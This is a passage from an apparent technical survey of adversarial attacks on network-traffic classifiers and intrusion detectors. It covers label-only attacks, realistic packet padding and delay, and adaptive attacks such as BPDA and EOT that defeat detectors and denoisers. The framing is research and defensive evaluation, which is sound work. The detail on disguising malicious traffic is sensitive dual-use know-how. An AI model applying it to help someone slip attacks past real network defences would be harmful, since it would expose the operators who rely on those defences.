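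Halving the steps probably accounts for most of the gain. When the boundary is curved, a full step can land well past the crossing point, and shorter steps stop nearer to it. Clipping large gradients should instead lengthen the steps, because DeepFool divides the score by the gradient's norm.

Dang and colleagues then retrained the network on adversarial examples. After retraining on BIM examples, it had 99.47% accuracy under BIM but only 25.26% under the original DeepFool. Retraining only on FGSM examples that were difficult for the network raised accuracy under DeepFool to 98.95%. That is suspiciously high, because DeepFool doesn't limit the size of its perturbations. The reason may be that the defence adds FGSM and BIM noise to inputs at test time, which could easily push a DeepFool input back across the boundary. The distances after retraining would be more informative than the accuracy.

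### The boundary attack, step by step

The boundary attack, which sees only the model's final label, works in the opposite direction, starting from a large change and shrinking it. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe this procedure:

1. Start from an input that already has a wrong label. For images, draw random pixels until the label is wrong. For a targeted attack, take any input that the model gives the target label.
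2. Draw a random step whose length is a fraction δ of the current distance to the original. Adjust it so that the distance stays the same.
3. Query the model. If the step has lost the wrong label, discard it and draw another.
4. Otherwise, move a small fraction s of the distance towards the original and query again. Keep the new point if its label is still wrong.
5. Adjust δ and s according to how often recent steps succeeded.
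6. Stop when s has shrunk almost to zero or the queries run out.

The sideways moves in step 2 let the attack move along the boundary to a point closer to the original flow. Suppose it starts from the non-video flow (0.2, 0.4, 0.8) and heads straight for the original, the toy video flow (0.6, 0.3, 0.4). It meets the bare classifier's boundary at (0.36, 0.36, 0.64), which is 0.345 from the original, more than twice the minimum distance of 0.160.

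Step 5 relies on a smooth boundary looking flat from close up, so a short sideways step should keep the wrong label about half the time. If far fewer steps succeed, δ is too large for the curve of the boundary, and the attack reduces it. If about half or more succeed, the attack increases δ. It adjusts s in a similar way, and s usually has to shrink as the attack nears the original.

With enough queries, the boundary attack can match attacks that use gradients. On CIFAR-10, its median squared distance per pixel value was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, against 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ for DeepFool. But it takes much more computation. On a large photograph classifier, DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations per image, while the boundary attack needed 1.2 million predictions.

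The boundary attack doesn't use gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding them. Brendel and colleagues tested it against defensive distillation, a way of training a network that makes its gradients almost vanish. FGSM failed completely against the distilled networks. The boundary attack's median distance between original and adversarial images (converted from squared distances) was only about 8% higher on MNIST and 52% higher on CIFAR-10 than for the undistilled networks. A detector's yes-or-no threshold also gives an attacker no useful gradient, so the boundary attack is a natural way to test detectors.

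### Query budgets and HopSkipJump

The boundary attack learns little from a failed step, because it simply discards it. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses both successes and failures to estimate the direction of the gradient. From a point x on the boundary, it sends B nearby probes in random directions u_b and computes:

g = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

Here φ is 1 if the classifier mislabels the probe and −1 if it doesn't. The attack steps in the direction g, halving the step until the label is wrong, and then uses a binary search to move back towards the original until it reaches the boundary. It starts with 100 probes per round and uses more later. Unlike the boundary attack, it also has a version for L-infinity distance.

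These are median distances for an untargeted attack on a CIFAR-10 network, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, L2 | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| HopSkipJump, L2 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Boundary attack, L-infinity | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| HopSkipJump, L-infinity | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

A tester who stopped the boundary attack after 1,000 queries would have measured an L2 distance about ten times as large as after 20,000. Test reports should therefore give the query budget, and testers should check that the distances have levelled off. Even a large budget may not be enough, since HopSkipJump was still improving on large photographs after 25,000 queries.

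*ADBA* (2024) saves further queries by comparing two directions without locating the boundary in either. If a change of a given size produces a wrong label in only one direction, that direction is better.

### Starting flows and discrete features

Random values are a poor starting point for an attack on an intrusion detector because the attacker needs a record labelled "benign", and random values may look malicious. A real benign flow is a better choice, but it has to match the malicious flow in every feature that the attacker cannot change. For example, if the malicious flow uses TCP and the benign flow uses UDP, the points between them have a protocol that is part TCP and part UDP.

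An attack's result can also depend on its starting point. When Brendel and colleagues attacked one image ten times, the results fell into two groups at similar distances. Chen and colleagues warn that a targeted HopSkipJump attack can get stuck if it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class. A tester can run the attack from several benign flows and keep the shortest distance.

Features such as packet counts cause a further problem because they take only whole values. If the tester rounds them after the attack has finished, a flow that is barely across the boundary may cross back. Rounding before every query avoids this, but it can leave HopSkipJump with no differences between the labels of its probes. Each probe's length is the current distance divided by the number of features. With 80 features and a distance of 0.5, a probe typically changes each feature by about 0.0007. If packet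 counts run from 0 to 100, one packet is 0.01 on the scaled axis, so the count rounds back to its old value. If the other features are as coarse, nearly every probe becomes the same flow and gets the same label, though longer probes would help. Rounding causes the same difficulty for DeepFool, since a 2% overshoot is often less than one packet.

### Querying the classifier or the defended system

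The boundary attack tests only the system it queries. If it queries the toy classifier without the defence, it should settle near the DeepFool flow, which the denoiser then restores. The defence therefore appears to work, even though the attack never queried it.

If the queries go through the autoencoder, the nearest point on the boundary is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It is 0.245 from the original, about one and a half times the distance for the bare classifier. The shares add up to 1, so its reconstruction error is 0 and no threshold can reject it. Lengthening the packet gap even slightly more changes the label, and the defended system accepts the flow.

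In this test, the tester must count a query as successful only if the detector passes the flow and the classifier mislabels the denoised version. The boundary attack works with any such yes-or-no rule if it starts from a point that satisfies the rule. Counting a rejected flow as a success would let the attack finish with flows that the defence had caught.

### Tiki-Taka: label-only attacks on intrusion detectors

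Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras (2020), in *Tiki-Taka*, tested five black-box attacks on three neural intrusion detectors: a plain network, a convolutional network and a convolutional network with recurrent layers. Each query represents a flow that the attacker sends, and the attacker can tell whether the detector let it through by whether the target replies.

The attacker could change 22 features, mainly timings, by at most 20% each, and had to keep related values consistent. For example, the mean gap plus or minus its standard deviation had to stay between the shortest and longest gaps. The success rates therefore apply to changes within fixed limits, even though most of the attacks search for the smallest change that succeeds.

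An extended version, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, reports results for 50,000 malicious flows from the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. These are averages over the three detectors when the only labels were benign and malicious:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries per success | Confidence in "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 30.9% | 357 | 74.6% |
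| HopSkipJump | 30.5% | 54,093 | 59.1% |
| Boundary attack | 30.2% | 29,793 | 59.1% |
| Opt-Attack | 26.1% | 9,496 | 60.3% |
| NES | 16.7% | 94,905 | 78.7% |

Pointwise adds noise until the label changes, then resets features one by one to their original values wherever the label stays wrong. Opt-Attack searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest, and NES estimates gradients from queries.

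HopSkipJump used more queries than the boundary attack, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found. However, the two comparisons measure different things, because Chen and colleagues compared distances after equal numbers of queries, whereas Zhang and colleagues let each attack run until it converged. The boundary attack and HopSkipJump left flows at about 59% confidence, not far above the 50% at which the label changes, so these flows would probably be easier for a denoiser to correct than those from Pointwise or NES.

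Zhang and colleagues then added three defences:

- *Voting* labels a flow benign only if all three networks agree. The boundary attack succeeded against this combination 8.0% of the time, compared with 20.1% against the most resistant single network.
- *Adversarial training* uses examples from FGSM and two iterative attacks. In new attacks on the retrained networks, most success rates fell, but that of NES against the recurrent network rose from 6.3% to 18.8%.
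- *Query detection* looks for many similar flows from one address. It stores the last 500 flows and raises an alarm if a new flow is, on average, very close to its 200 nearest neighbours.

Adding query detection to the retrained networks reduced the success rate to about 6% for four of the attacks and to zero for NES. The detector usually raised the alarm at query 201, as soon as it had 200 earlier flows to compare, and it raised no false alarms on simulated streams of training traffic.

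Most of the attacks that still succeeded needed only one query, which means the detector had already mislabelled the original flow. Many of these were infiltration flows, in which an intruder operates from inside the network. Infiltration made up 10.4% of the test flows, and before the defences were added, about 56% of it evaded the detectors under the boundary attack. That is 5.8% of all flows, close to the 6% that remained after the defences were added. The original success rates therefore probably include some ordinary classification errors. A tester should remove flows that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, or count them separately.

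Query detection keeps a separate record for each address, so an attacker with many addresses could evade it by sending fewer than 200 queries from each. The tests did not include this attack. An attacker could also search on a surrogate and send only the finished flow. Before the defences were added, 70% of the adversarial flows that fooled the convolutional network also fooled the plain one, but only 22% of those that fooled the plain network fooled the convolutional one.

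## Checking that perturbed inputs could be real traffic

The attacks described so far are *feature-space* attacks, which change the numbers that the classifier receives. An attacker on a real network has to send packets. A *problem-space* attack changes those packets, and the metering device then computes new features from them. *Defending against adversarial machine learning attacks using hierarchical learning* (McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Sheatsley and colleagues that most adversarial examples in intrusion and malware detection break at least one rule of their domain.

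Flow statistics can't easily be converted back into packets. Many different packet sequences can share the same statistics, and some combinations of statistics match no sequence at all. Image attacks have less of this problem because their features are pixels, which can be saved directly as a picture.

Given a flow of 10 packets with 5,000 bytes in total and a mean packet size of 500 bytes, a feature-space attack might return 10.3 packets, 5,200 bytes and a mean of 480. A real flow can't have 10.3 packets, and even after rounding to 10, the mean would have to be 520 to match the total. An attacker could produce that total and mean by padding two packets by 100 bytes each, but this would also change the bytes per second and probably the largest packet size, whether or not those changes help to fool the classifier.

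### Five kinds of constraint

- *Ranges and whole numbers.* A packet count is a positive whole number, a time gap cannot be negative, and a packet on an ordinary network holds at most 1,500 bytes.
- *Protocol rules.* A flow uses one transport protocol, a UDP flow has no TCP flags, and each packet's length and checksum fields have to match its contents.
- *Dependent features.* Total bytes equal the packet count times the mean size. The shortest gap between packets cannot exceed the mean gap, and the mean gap cannot exceed the longest.
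- *Fields outside the attacker's control.* A client cannot choose how large a server's replies are. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues point out that two endpoints create a flow together, and neither knows in advance everything it will contain.
- *Preserved function.* The altered traffic still has to do its job. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Traffic Against Deep-Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System in Industrial IoT*, give the example of a denial-of-service attack that no longer delivers many packets in a short time. It has stopped being an attack, so a classifier that labels it benign is right.

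The limits on a perturbation depend on who the attacker is. An intruder scanning someone else's server controls only one side of the connection. In the setting of Wu and colleagues, the attacker is a censored user, and a cooperating relay beyond the censor can pad and delay the packets coming back.

### How impossible flows distort a test

The toy FGSM flow, (0.48, 0.42, 0.28), breaks the rule on dependent features. Its byte shares, 0.48 and 0.28, add up to 0.76 instead of 1, so 24% of its bytes would have to travel in neither direction.

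This lets the attacker make a change that is impossible in real traffic, where lowering the download share by ε raises the upload share by ε, so the score falls by 2ε. FGSM lowers both shares, so the score falls by 4ε. Lengthening the packet gap lowers the score by another 2ε in either case. The best valid attack therefore lowers the score by 4ε and needs ε above 0.15 to change the label, while FGSM lowers it by 6ε and needs ε above 0.1. At ε = 0.12, FGSM changes the label, but the best valid flow, (0.48, 0.42, 0.52), still scores 0.12 and keeps the label "video". The FGSM test therefore makes the bare classifier look weaker than it is.

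With a detector in place, the error is in the opposite direction, and testing with invalid flows makes the defence look stronger than it is. At ε = 0.16, the FGSM flow is (0.44, 0.46, 0.24), and its reconstruction error of 0.226 is well above a threshold of 0.10. The valid flow at the same budget is (0.44, 0.46, 0.56), which scores −0.04 and has a reconstruction error of 0. The detector catches the FGSM flow because its feature values are inconsistent with each other, but it misses the valid flow, which an attacker could send.

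Sending the perturbed flow would require padding and delay. If the original flow carried 60,000 bytes down and 40,000 up, adding about 36,400 bytes of padding to the upload packets would reduce the download share from 0.60 to 0.44.

The published accuracy of a defended system can contain both errors. Correcting for them afterwards requires knowing which adversarial flows were possible, so the tester has to enforce the constraints during the attack.

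### A procedure for valid tests

1. Sort the features into those the attacker can change, those that depend on others, and those that stay fixed. For each changeable feature, note whether it can go down as well as up.
2. Let the attack choose values only for the changeable features, and recompute the dependent ones after every step.
3. Move the result to the nearest valid values by rounding and clipping. A stronger option is to edit the packets and extract the features again, with the same tool that the classifier uses.
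4. Confirm that the traffic still works. The packets should parse and cross a network, and a disguised port scan should still find the open ports.

Flows that fail a check should count as failed attacks. Wu and colleagues used this rule, and it matters for some methods. In their study, only 52.7% of flows from BAP and 78.5% of flows from Amoeba, two earlier attacks, passed the checks.

Step 2 also changes the gradient. In the toy system, the score rises at a rate of 3 as x1 increases if x3 stays fixed, but only 2 if x3 falls to match. An attack that ignores the link between x1 and x3 can step in the wrong direction. If the score were x1 + 3\*x3, lowering x1 by 0.1 would seem to reduce the score, but x3 would rise by 0.1, so the score would increase by 0.2.

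Real feature extractors count packets, sort them into flows and cut off long inputs, so a gradient often cannot pass through them. A tester can then search over packet edits with an attack that needs only labels, such as the boundary attack or HopSkipJump, and each query has to pass through the extractor.

Rounding should happen inside the attack, too, because rounding afterwards can undo the perturbation, as it did with PANDA.

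### A2PM: limits learned from the data

Writing out every rule for 80 features is slow, so some attack methods derive their limits from recorded traffic. A2PM, the adaptative perturbation pattern method, records the interval that each numeric feature covers in each class, and which values of categorical features, such as ports, protocols and connection flags, occur together. It then alters malicious flows within those patterns. For example, in a short denial-of-service attack, the shortest gap between packets should not exceed the highest value recorded for that class, because a slower attack might not overload the server.

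A2PM needs only the model's predicted labels. In tests on two datasets of traffic from connected devices, it had up to 30 attempts per malicious flow against four models built from decision trees. On IoT-23, all four had over 99% accuracy before the attack, and XGBoost fell furthest, to 68.35%. On Bot-IoT, LightGBM fell to 26.04%. Isolation forest, which looks for outliers without using labels, fell to 34.31%, although it had scored below 85% before the attack. These figures exclude benign flows, which A2PM did not alter and which would have made the drops look smaller.

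Adding one altered copy of each malicious flow to the training data kept three of the four models above 97% on Bot-IoT under attack. But A2PM generated both the training copies and the test flows, so the test favours the defence, as it does when a denoiser is trained and tested on the same attack.

Learned intervals rule out many absurd flows, but they don't ensure that features are consistent with each other. A flow's packet count, mean packet size and byte total can each fall within its learned interval even when the count times the mean doesn't equal the total. The tests also changed only feature values and produced no packets to replay.

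### McCarthy and colleagues: 90.25% evasion

McCarthy and colleagues judged realism by whether altered features stayed within their usual range. They trained a neural network on CICIDS2017 to tell benign traffic from 24 kinds of attack traffic. They then trained a surrogate and attacked it with JSMA, which changes the most influential features, aiming for the label "benign". From 20 combinations of settings, they chose one that changed at most 2% of the features, with a perturbation size of 0.05. They called the resulting flows functionality-preserving because the flows looked like the originals on a plot of the minimum, median and maximum of selected features.

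Of 2,063 malicious flows, 201 kept their correct label, which gives the reported evasion rate of 90.25%. However, the rows of the results table add up to 2,148, which would make the rate 90.6%. In 18 of the 24 classes, no flow kept its correct label.

Flows kept their labels far more often in the ten classes of "attempted" attacks, which did not succeed, for example because they transmitted no data. These classes account for 194 of the 201 flows that kept their labels. In the other 14 classes, 99.4% of flows lost theirs.

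The count has a weakness, because it is based on how many flows kept the correct label. A port scan mistaken for a botnet would count as a success for the attacker, although it would still raise an alarm. The attacker's goal can make a large difference to the result. When A2PM attacked a LightGBM model that classifies traffic by attack type, accuracy on IoT-23 was 32.11% when the attack aimed for any wrong label and 57.78% when it aimed for "benign".

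The claim about preserved function is weaker still. Even if each feature has an ordinary value, there may be no packets that could produce all those values together. Changing very few features may make such packets less likely to exist, since editing a real packet usually alters several statistics at once. McCarthy and colleagues leave further logical and mathematical constraints to future work. Their result is good evidence that the network was sensitive to small input changes, but much weaker evidence that 90% of real attacks could get past it.

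The defence first assigns a flow to a broad group, such as all denial-of-service attacks, and then to a class within it. Averaged over seven ways of forming the groups, the F1 score under attack rose from 0.33 to 0.61. The attacker generated the adversarial flows using a surrogate for the ungrouped network, without knowing about the grouping.

### Errors in the datasets

The original flows in a test may also be wrong. McCarthy and colleagues report that Engelen and colleagues found errors in CICFlowMeter, the tool that computed the features in CICIDS2017, and that the ready-made dataset contains the same errors. Engelen and colleagues released a corrected tool and dataset, which McCarthy and colleagues used. A validity check that takes its limits from the faulty version could accept impossible flows or reject real ones. Flows from unsuccessful attacks cannot be used to show that a disguise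 preserves harm, because they did no harm to begin with. Rare classes also need care when a dataset is balanced. McCarthy and colleagues balanced their data to 300 flows per class, but CICIDS2017 has only 11 flows for Heartbleed, an attack that reads a server's memory, so nearly all of the 300 must be copies or blends of those 11. They split the data into training and test sets after balancing it, so near-identical flows probably ended up in both.

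### NetDiffuser and MANDA

Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), in *NetDiffuser*, set out to make adversarial flows that look natural enough to pass a detector. Their method first picks the features to change by measuring the correlation r between every pair and converting it to a distance:

d = √(2(1 − r))

It groups features that lie close together and treats the ungrouped ones as independent enough to change. This selected 30 of 77 features in CICIDS2017 and 16 of 39 in UNSW-NB15.

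In the toy system, the two byte shares determine each other completely, but the method would treat them as unrelated. One share falls as the other rises, so r = −1 and d = 2, the largest possible distance. Pairwise correlation can also miss a rule that links three features, such as total bytes, packet count and mean size.

NetDiffuser then adds noise to a flow and removes it step by step with a diffusion model. At each step, it also applies FGSM, PGD or another gradient attack to the selected features, until the classifier mislabels the flow. The denoising makes the flow more like ordinary traffic. As published, however, the algorithm adds noise to every feature and denoises every feature, including those the gradient attack leaves alone. Kumar and colleagues describe the starting point as pure Gaussian noise. If so little of the original flow survives, the result may no longer be the attack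 it is labelled as.

They tested two earlier detectors, including MANDA, which compares the classifier with a second model and checks how close a flow lies to the decision boundary. These results are for a network with one hidden layer on UNSW-NB15, where accuracy on clean flows was 89.12%. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial flow higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

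| Attack | Accuracy without MANDA | Accuracy after MANDA's filtering | MANDA's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.43% | 62.23% | 0.918 |
| NetDiffuser with FGSM | 65.71% | 46.84% | 0.758 |
| PGD | 16.43% | 63.72% | 0.917 |
| NetDiffuser with PGD | 67.48% | 48.32% | 0.758 |

MANDA was clearly worse at recognising NetDiffuser's flows, which fits the idea that detectors succeed partly by detecting unnatural combinations of values. The size of the effect varied, and on CICIDS2017, with the same kind of network, MANDA's AUC fell only from 0.890 to 0.858 for the FGSM versions. The abstract gives a reduction of "at least 0.267", but that is the largest fall in the results for MANDA.

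NetDiffuser did far less damage than FGSM to the undefended classifier. It did more damage than FGSM only after MANDA filtered the traffic, which lowered accuracy under NetDiffuser from 65.71% to 46.84%. An operator facing this attack would therefore have had higher accuracy with MANDA switched off. For filtering to lower accuracy, MANDA must have removed a larger share of the correctly classified flows than of the misclassified ones. Kumar and colleagues compute their attack success rate from the accuracy after filtering, so the 47.45% they report for NetDiffuser with FGSM includes harm done by the detector.

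The evidence that NetDiffuser's flows are valid is statistical. They were closer to real data than those of the plain attacks on several measures, such as the distance between distributions and the correlations between features. However, a set of flows can resemble real traffic on average even if individual flows are invalid. Kumar and colleagues also inspected some of the flows by hand, but they did not rebuild packets.

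### Injecting bytes and packets

An attack that edits packets avoids most of these doubts, because the extractor computes the dependent features. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues proposed three early attacks of this kind in 2020, one for each form of input:

- *AdvPad* adds bytes at the start or end of a packet's payload, to fool classifiers that read single packets.
- *AdvPay* inserts a dummy packet with a chosen payload among the first packets of a flow, to fool classifiers that read the flow's bytes.
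- *AdvBurst* adds dummy packets at the end of a burst, which is a run of packets in one direction, to fool classifiers that use packet sizes or timing.

All three compute the perturbation in advance from recorded traffic and apply the same one to every new flow or packet of a class. The sender therefore doesn't need to know what a call or chat will contain before it starts, but one perturbation has to work for many different flows.

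The position of added bytes can determine whether an attack succeeds. In *Adversarial Pre-Padding*, Jing, Fan and colleagues (2025) added random bytes to the ends of packets and found that ET-BERT, a large pre-trained classifier, kept an accuracy of about 98% because it hardly uses the later bytes. Given only the first 32 bytes of each packet, it was more than 99% accurate on both datasets they tried. They therefore inserted bytes just before the payload and overwrote parts of the TCP header, such as the sequence number, choosing the values by reinforcement learning. This cut accuracy from 99% to as little as 25.68%. Testing only padding at the end would have made ET-BERT appear robust.

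Jing and colleagues recalculate the length and checksum fields so that routers will forward the packets. The receiver must restore the original headers, so both ends must run the software. The method therefore suits two people hiding their conversation, but not an intruder attacking a server that doesn't run the software. A firewall that tracks TCP connections might also reject packets with altered sequence numbers.

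Yao and colleagues work with industrial networks and assume no such help. They convert each packet into a list of values that they can turn back into a packet. They then use a neural network to change the timing, protocol layer and payload size within set limits, and extract the features again. They report raising evasion by up to 99%, and by 30% when the attacker did not know which features the detector used.

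### NetGuise: from projection to replay

NetGuise, by Wu and colleagues, builds the constraints into the attack itself. For a packet of s bytes, with a maximum size of M and a remaining padding budget of B, the padding is:

Δs = σ(o) · min(M − s, B)

Here, o is the neural network's raw output, and σ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. A 1,400-byte packet with a limit of 1,500 can gain at most 100 bytes, however much budget remains. A similar formula sets the delay. By default, padding may add up to 30% to the bytes and delays up to 50% to the duration.

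NetGuise can only add to traffic, so some disguises are easier than others. Disguising the traffic that controls infected machines as video streaming mostly requires larger packets and succeeded 85.8% of the time. Disguising voice calls as chat requires longer gaps between packets and succeeded 78.5% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also changed what the classifier could see. Targeted evasion means that the classifier chose the specific label the attacker wanted:

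| Classifier's input | F1 score on clean traffic | Targeted evasion |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 packets | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| First 50 packets | 98.8% | 43.6% |
| First 100 packets | 97.7% | 26.1% |
| Packet directions and timing only | 62.1% | 42.3% |
| Packet directions only | 41.5% | 2.74% |

Watching 100 packets does not reduce accuracy on clean traffic, but its strong result as a defence came from a test in which NetGuise still changed only the first 30 packets. The classifier could still see the original application's traffic in the other 70. An attacker who knew about the longer window would keep padding, and the 26.1% result is little evidence of how that would turn out. Removing packet sizes and timing from the classifier's input is a more dependable obstacle, because NetGuise cannot change packet directions, but it leaves the classifier barely usable.

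In all these tests, the attacker saw all 30 packets before changing any, which is impossible on a live connection. Without that advantage, NetGuise's success rate on a mobile traffic dataset fell from 81.8% to 5.6%. Seeing future packets can therefore inflate an attack's success rate as much as impossible feature values can, even if every altered flow is valid.

To check validity, Wu and colleagues wrote the flows out as packets and replayed them. The replay tool sent every packet, and the analysis program Wireshark raised no warnings. They then sent 200 flows through a software test network, captured them where a censor would sit, and classified them again. Targeted evasion was 80.1%, compared with 3.2% for unaltered flows. Evasion fell by about 1.5 percentage points for disguises that relied on padding and about 3 for those that relied on timing, because the test network shifted packet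 times by about 2 milliseconds.

A replay sends recorded packets on a schedule, so it cannot show how a live voice call would cope with the added delay. The disguise is also incomplete, because NetGuise does not change the fingerprint in the opening message of an encrypted connection, which depends on the software that sent it. A censor could notice a flow with the packet sizes of one application and the fingerprint of another.

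## Attacking the whole defended system

An attack on the bare classifier only has to find a flow that the classifier mislabels. If D is the detector's score, τ its threshold, AE the denoiser and C the classifier, an adversarial flow x′ within the budget gets past the whole defence only if both of these hold:

D(x′) ≤ τ and C(AE(x′)) ≠ y

Perturbations computed from C alone meet these conditions only by chance. If they fail, the tester learns only that some perturbations chosen for a different function did not work on the defended system. Robust accuracy depends on the strongest perturbation within the budget, and a tester who attacks C alone never searches for it. Merzouk and colleagues tested their diffusion purifier only in this way.

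An adaptive test searches for flows that meet both conditions. The usual order is:

1. Take the gradient through the denoiser and classifier together.
2. Include the detector in the attack's objective.
3. Replace any part that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation.
4. Average the gradient over the defence's random choices.
5. Repeat the attack using only the full system's final output.

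### The gradient through the denoiser

The toy classifier's score, 3\*x1 − 2\*x2 + x3 − 1, has the gradient (3, −2, 1). If the autoencoder first projects the flow onto the plane x1 + x3 = 1, the score becomes x1 − 2\*x2 − x3 + 1, with the gradient (1, −2, −1). The sign for x3, the share of bytes sent by the user, has flipped, so an attack on the defended system should raise x3 rather than lower it as an attack on the bare classifier does.

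Following the combined gradient moves the video flow from (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a change of (−0.1, 0.2, 0.1). The boundary attack should find the same boundary point if it queries the full system. The L2 distance is 0.6/√6, or about 0.245, compared with 0.160 for the undefended classifier. The reconstruction error at the new point is 0, so the denoiser has nothing to remove.

An attack on the combined score needs an L-infinity budget above 0.15, compared with 0.10 for an attack on the bare classifier, so the defence gains 0.05. Under FGSM computed from the bare classifier, the projection had appeared to withstand budgets up to 0.3, which is twice the true limit and would have meant a gain of 0.20.

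Even this gain disappears for an attacker who has to send real packets. Byte shares in real traffic always add up to 1, so the best valid attack on the bare classifier already needed a budget above 0.15. The toy denoiser protects only against flows that cannot occur in real traffic. A trained autoencoder learns more detailed patterns than this one rule and may restrict a real attacker more, but only an adaptive test with valid flows can show whether it does.

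Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, needed only this first step to break APE-GAN, an image purifier trained on FGSM examples. They took the gradient through the purifier and succeeded every time. The mean L2 distance rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. The mean distance between the adversarial images and the originals was 4.3 before purification and 5.8 after, so the purifier enlarged the perturbation it was supposed to remove.

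### Adding the detector to the objective

A detector's yes-or-no answer has no useful gradient, but the score behind it usually does. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change can minimise this sum:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · L(x′) + d · max(D(x′) − τ, 0)

L is the classification term, computed after denoising, and c and d are weights that the attacker tunes. The last term is 0 whenever the flow's detector score is under the threshold, so the attack doesn't try to lower the score further. With a fixed budget, the attacker can instead treat the threshold as a constraint. Each step then lowers the detector's score if the flow is over the threshold, and otherwise pushes the flow towards a wrong label.

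The classification term L also needs a lower limit. Suppose one candidate flow crosses the boundary by 0.50 but exceeds the detector's threshold by 0.10, while another crosses by 0.01 and stays under the threshold. If we ignore the distance term and set both weights to 1, the totals are −0.40 and −0.01, so the attack would choose the first flow, which the detector rejects. If L stops falling at −0.01, the totals become 0.09 and −0.01, and the attack chooses the second flow, which gets past both the classifier and the detector.

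In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. They found that many published evaluations used inconsistent losses, so the attacks could have failed even with a perfect optimiser.

One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied adds random noise to an input image and flags the image if the logits change more than they would for a clean one. Its designers had reported that it detected 71.4% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images whose pixels were changed by up to 8 brightness levels. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce unusual images. PGD's images make the classifier abnormally confident, while the Carlini-Wagner attack stops so close to the decision boundary that noise often changes the label.

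They therefore picked a clean image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector flagged only 17% of the altered inputs. A version with ten sources of noise flagged 10%. When they also averaged over the noise while matching the logits, the detector flagged none, fewer than it flags among clean images.

An intruder could do the same with a recorded benign flow as the target. This attack would be a natural test for MANDA, whose decision-boundary score also depends on how noise changes the output, and for Danesh and colleagues' detector, which measures distances between hidden-layer values.

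### Obfuscated gradients and BPDA

Some defences leave the attacker with a gradient that is missing or misleading. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three kinds of these obfuscated gradients:

- *Shattered gradients* come from steps that are not differentiable or are numerically unstable. In a traffic system, rounding and decision trees have this effect.
- *Stochastic gradients* come from randomness in the network or in how the system transforms the input.
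- *Exploding or vanishing gradients* come from long chains of computation. A diffusion purifier that runs the same network dozens of times is at risk of this, and it also adds random noise.

Many early defences had this problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee, all accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks reduced six of them to about 0% accuracy and partly broke the seventh, while staying within the attacker limits set in the original papers.

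The technique for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real system forwards to get its output, but replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Rounding, for example, turns 10.3 packets into 10, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Since its output is always close to its input, the attacker can compute the gradient as if rounding returned the input unchanged.

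A poor substitute can make a defence look strong again. If a tester treats the whole toy autoencoder as returning its input unchanged, the gradient is again (3, −2, 1), and the attack has to move the video flow by (−0.3, 0.2, −0.1) to reach the boundary. That is an L2 distance of 0.374, about 50% more than necessary, and the reconstruction error is 0.283, which a detector would easily catch. Ordinary autoencoders are differentiable, so the tester should use their real gradients and save BPDA for non-differentiable steps such as rounding.

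### Averaging over random choices

If a defence makes random choices, the gradient from one run fits only the choices made in that run. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, runs the system n times and averages the results:

(1/n) Σ ∇ₓL(f_rᵢ(x))

Here f_rᵢ is the system with its i-th set of random choices.

Suppose the toy defence picks at random between two autoencoders, the projection and one that keeps x1 and x2 and sets x3 to 1 − x1. An attack on the second alone moves the video flow to (0.45, 0.45, 0.4), an L2 distance of 0.212. The score is then 0 with the second autoencoder but 0.15 with the projection, so the attack fails whenever the defence picks the projection. Meng and Chen saw the same pattern when they attacked one of MagNet's autoencoders and defended with another.

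Both autoencoders return the flow (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) unchanged, so it scores 0 with each. It is also the nearest boundary point when the projection is used alone, so adding the second autoencoder does not increase the distance the attacker must cover. Autoencoders that reconstruct the same clean traffic well probably learn similar surfaces. If so, choosing among them at random does little against a perturbation that runs along those surfaces.

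Averaging gradients can also help an attack on a defence with no randomness. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer, so that tiny input changes make its output jump. Its designers had reported 13.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and 50.0% when they added adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the input at each of 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0% and 0.16% respectively.

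EOT does not fix a badly chosen objective. The original evaluation of the noise-based detector combined PGD with EOT, but the attack still produced overconfident images that the detector could recognise.

### Label-only queries to the full system

The boundary attack and HopSkipJump need no gradient, so they provide an independent check on the first four steps. The tester runs them against the complete system and counts each rejected flow as a failed attack attempt. If the defence is randomised, the tester can repeat each query and take the most common outcome.

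If a label-only attack finds adversarial flows closer to the originals than the gradient attack does, the gradient attack has a fault. Tramèr and colleagues say that label-only attacks can match gradient attacks if the tester runs them until they converge. Because the tester owns the system, they can make far more queries than a deployed version would allow.

### Two attacks on MagNet

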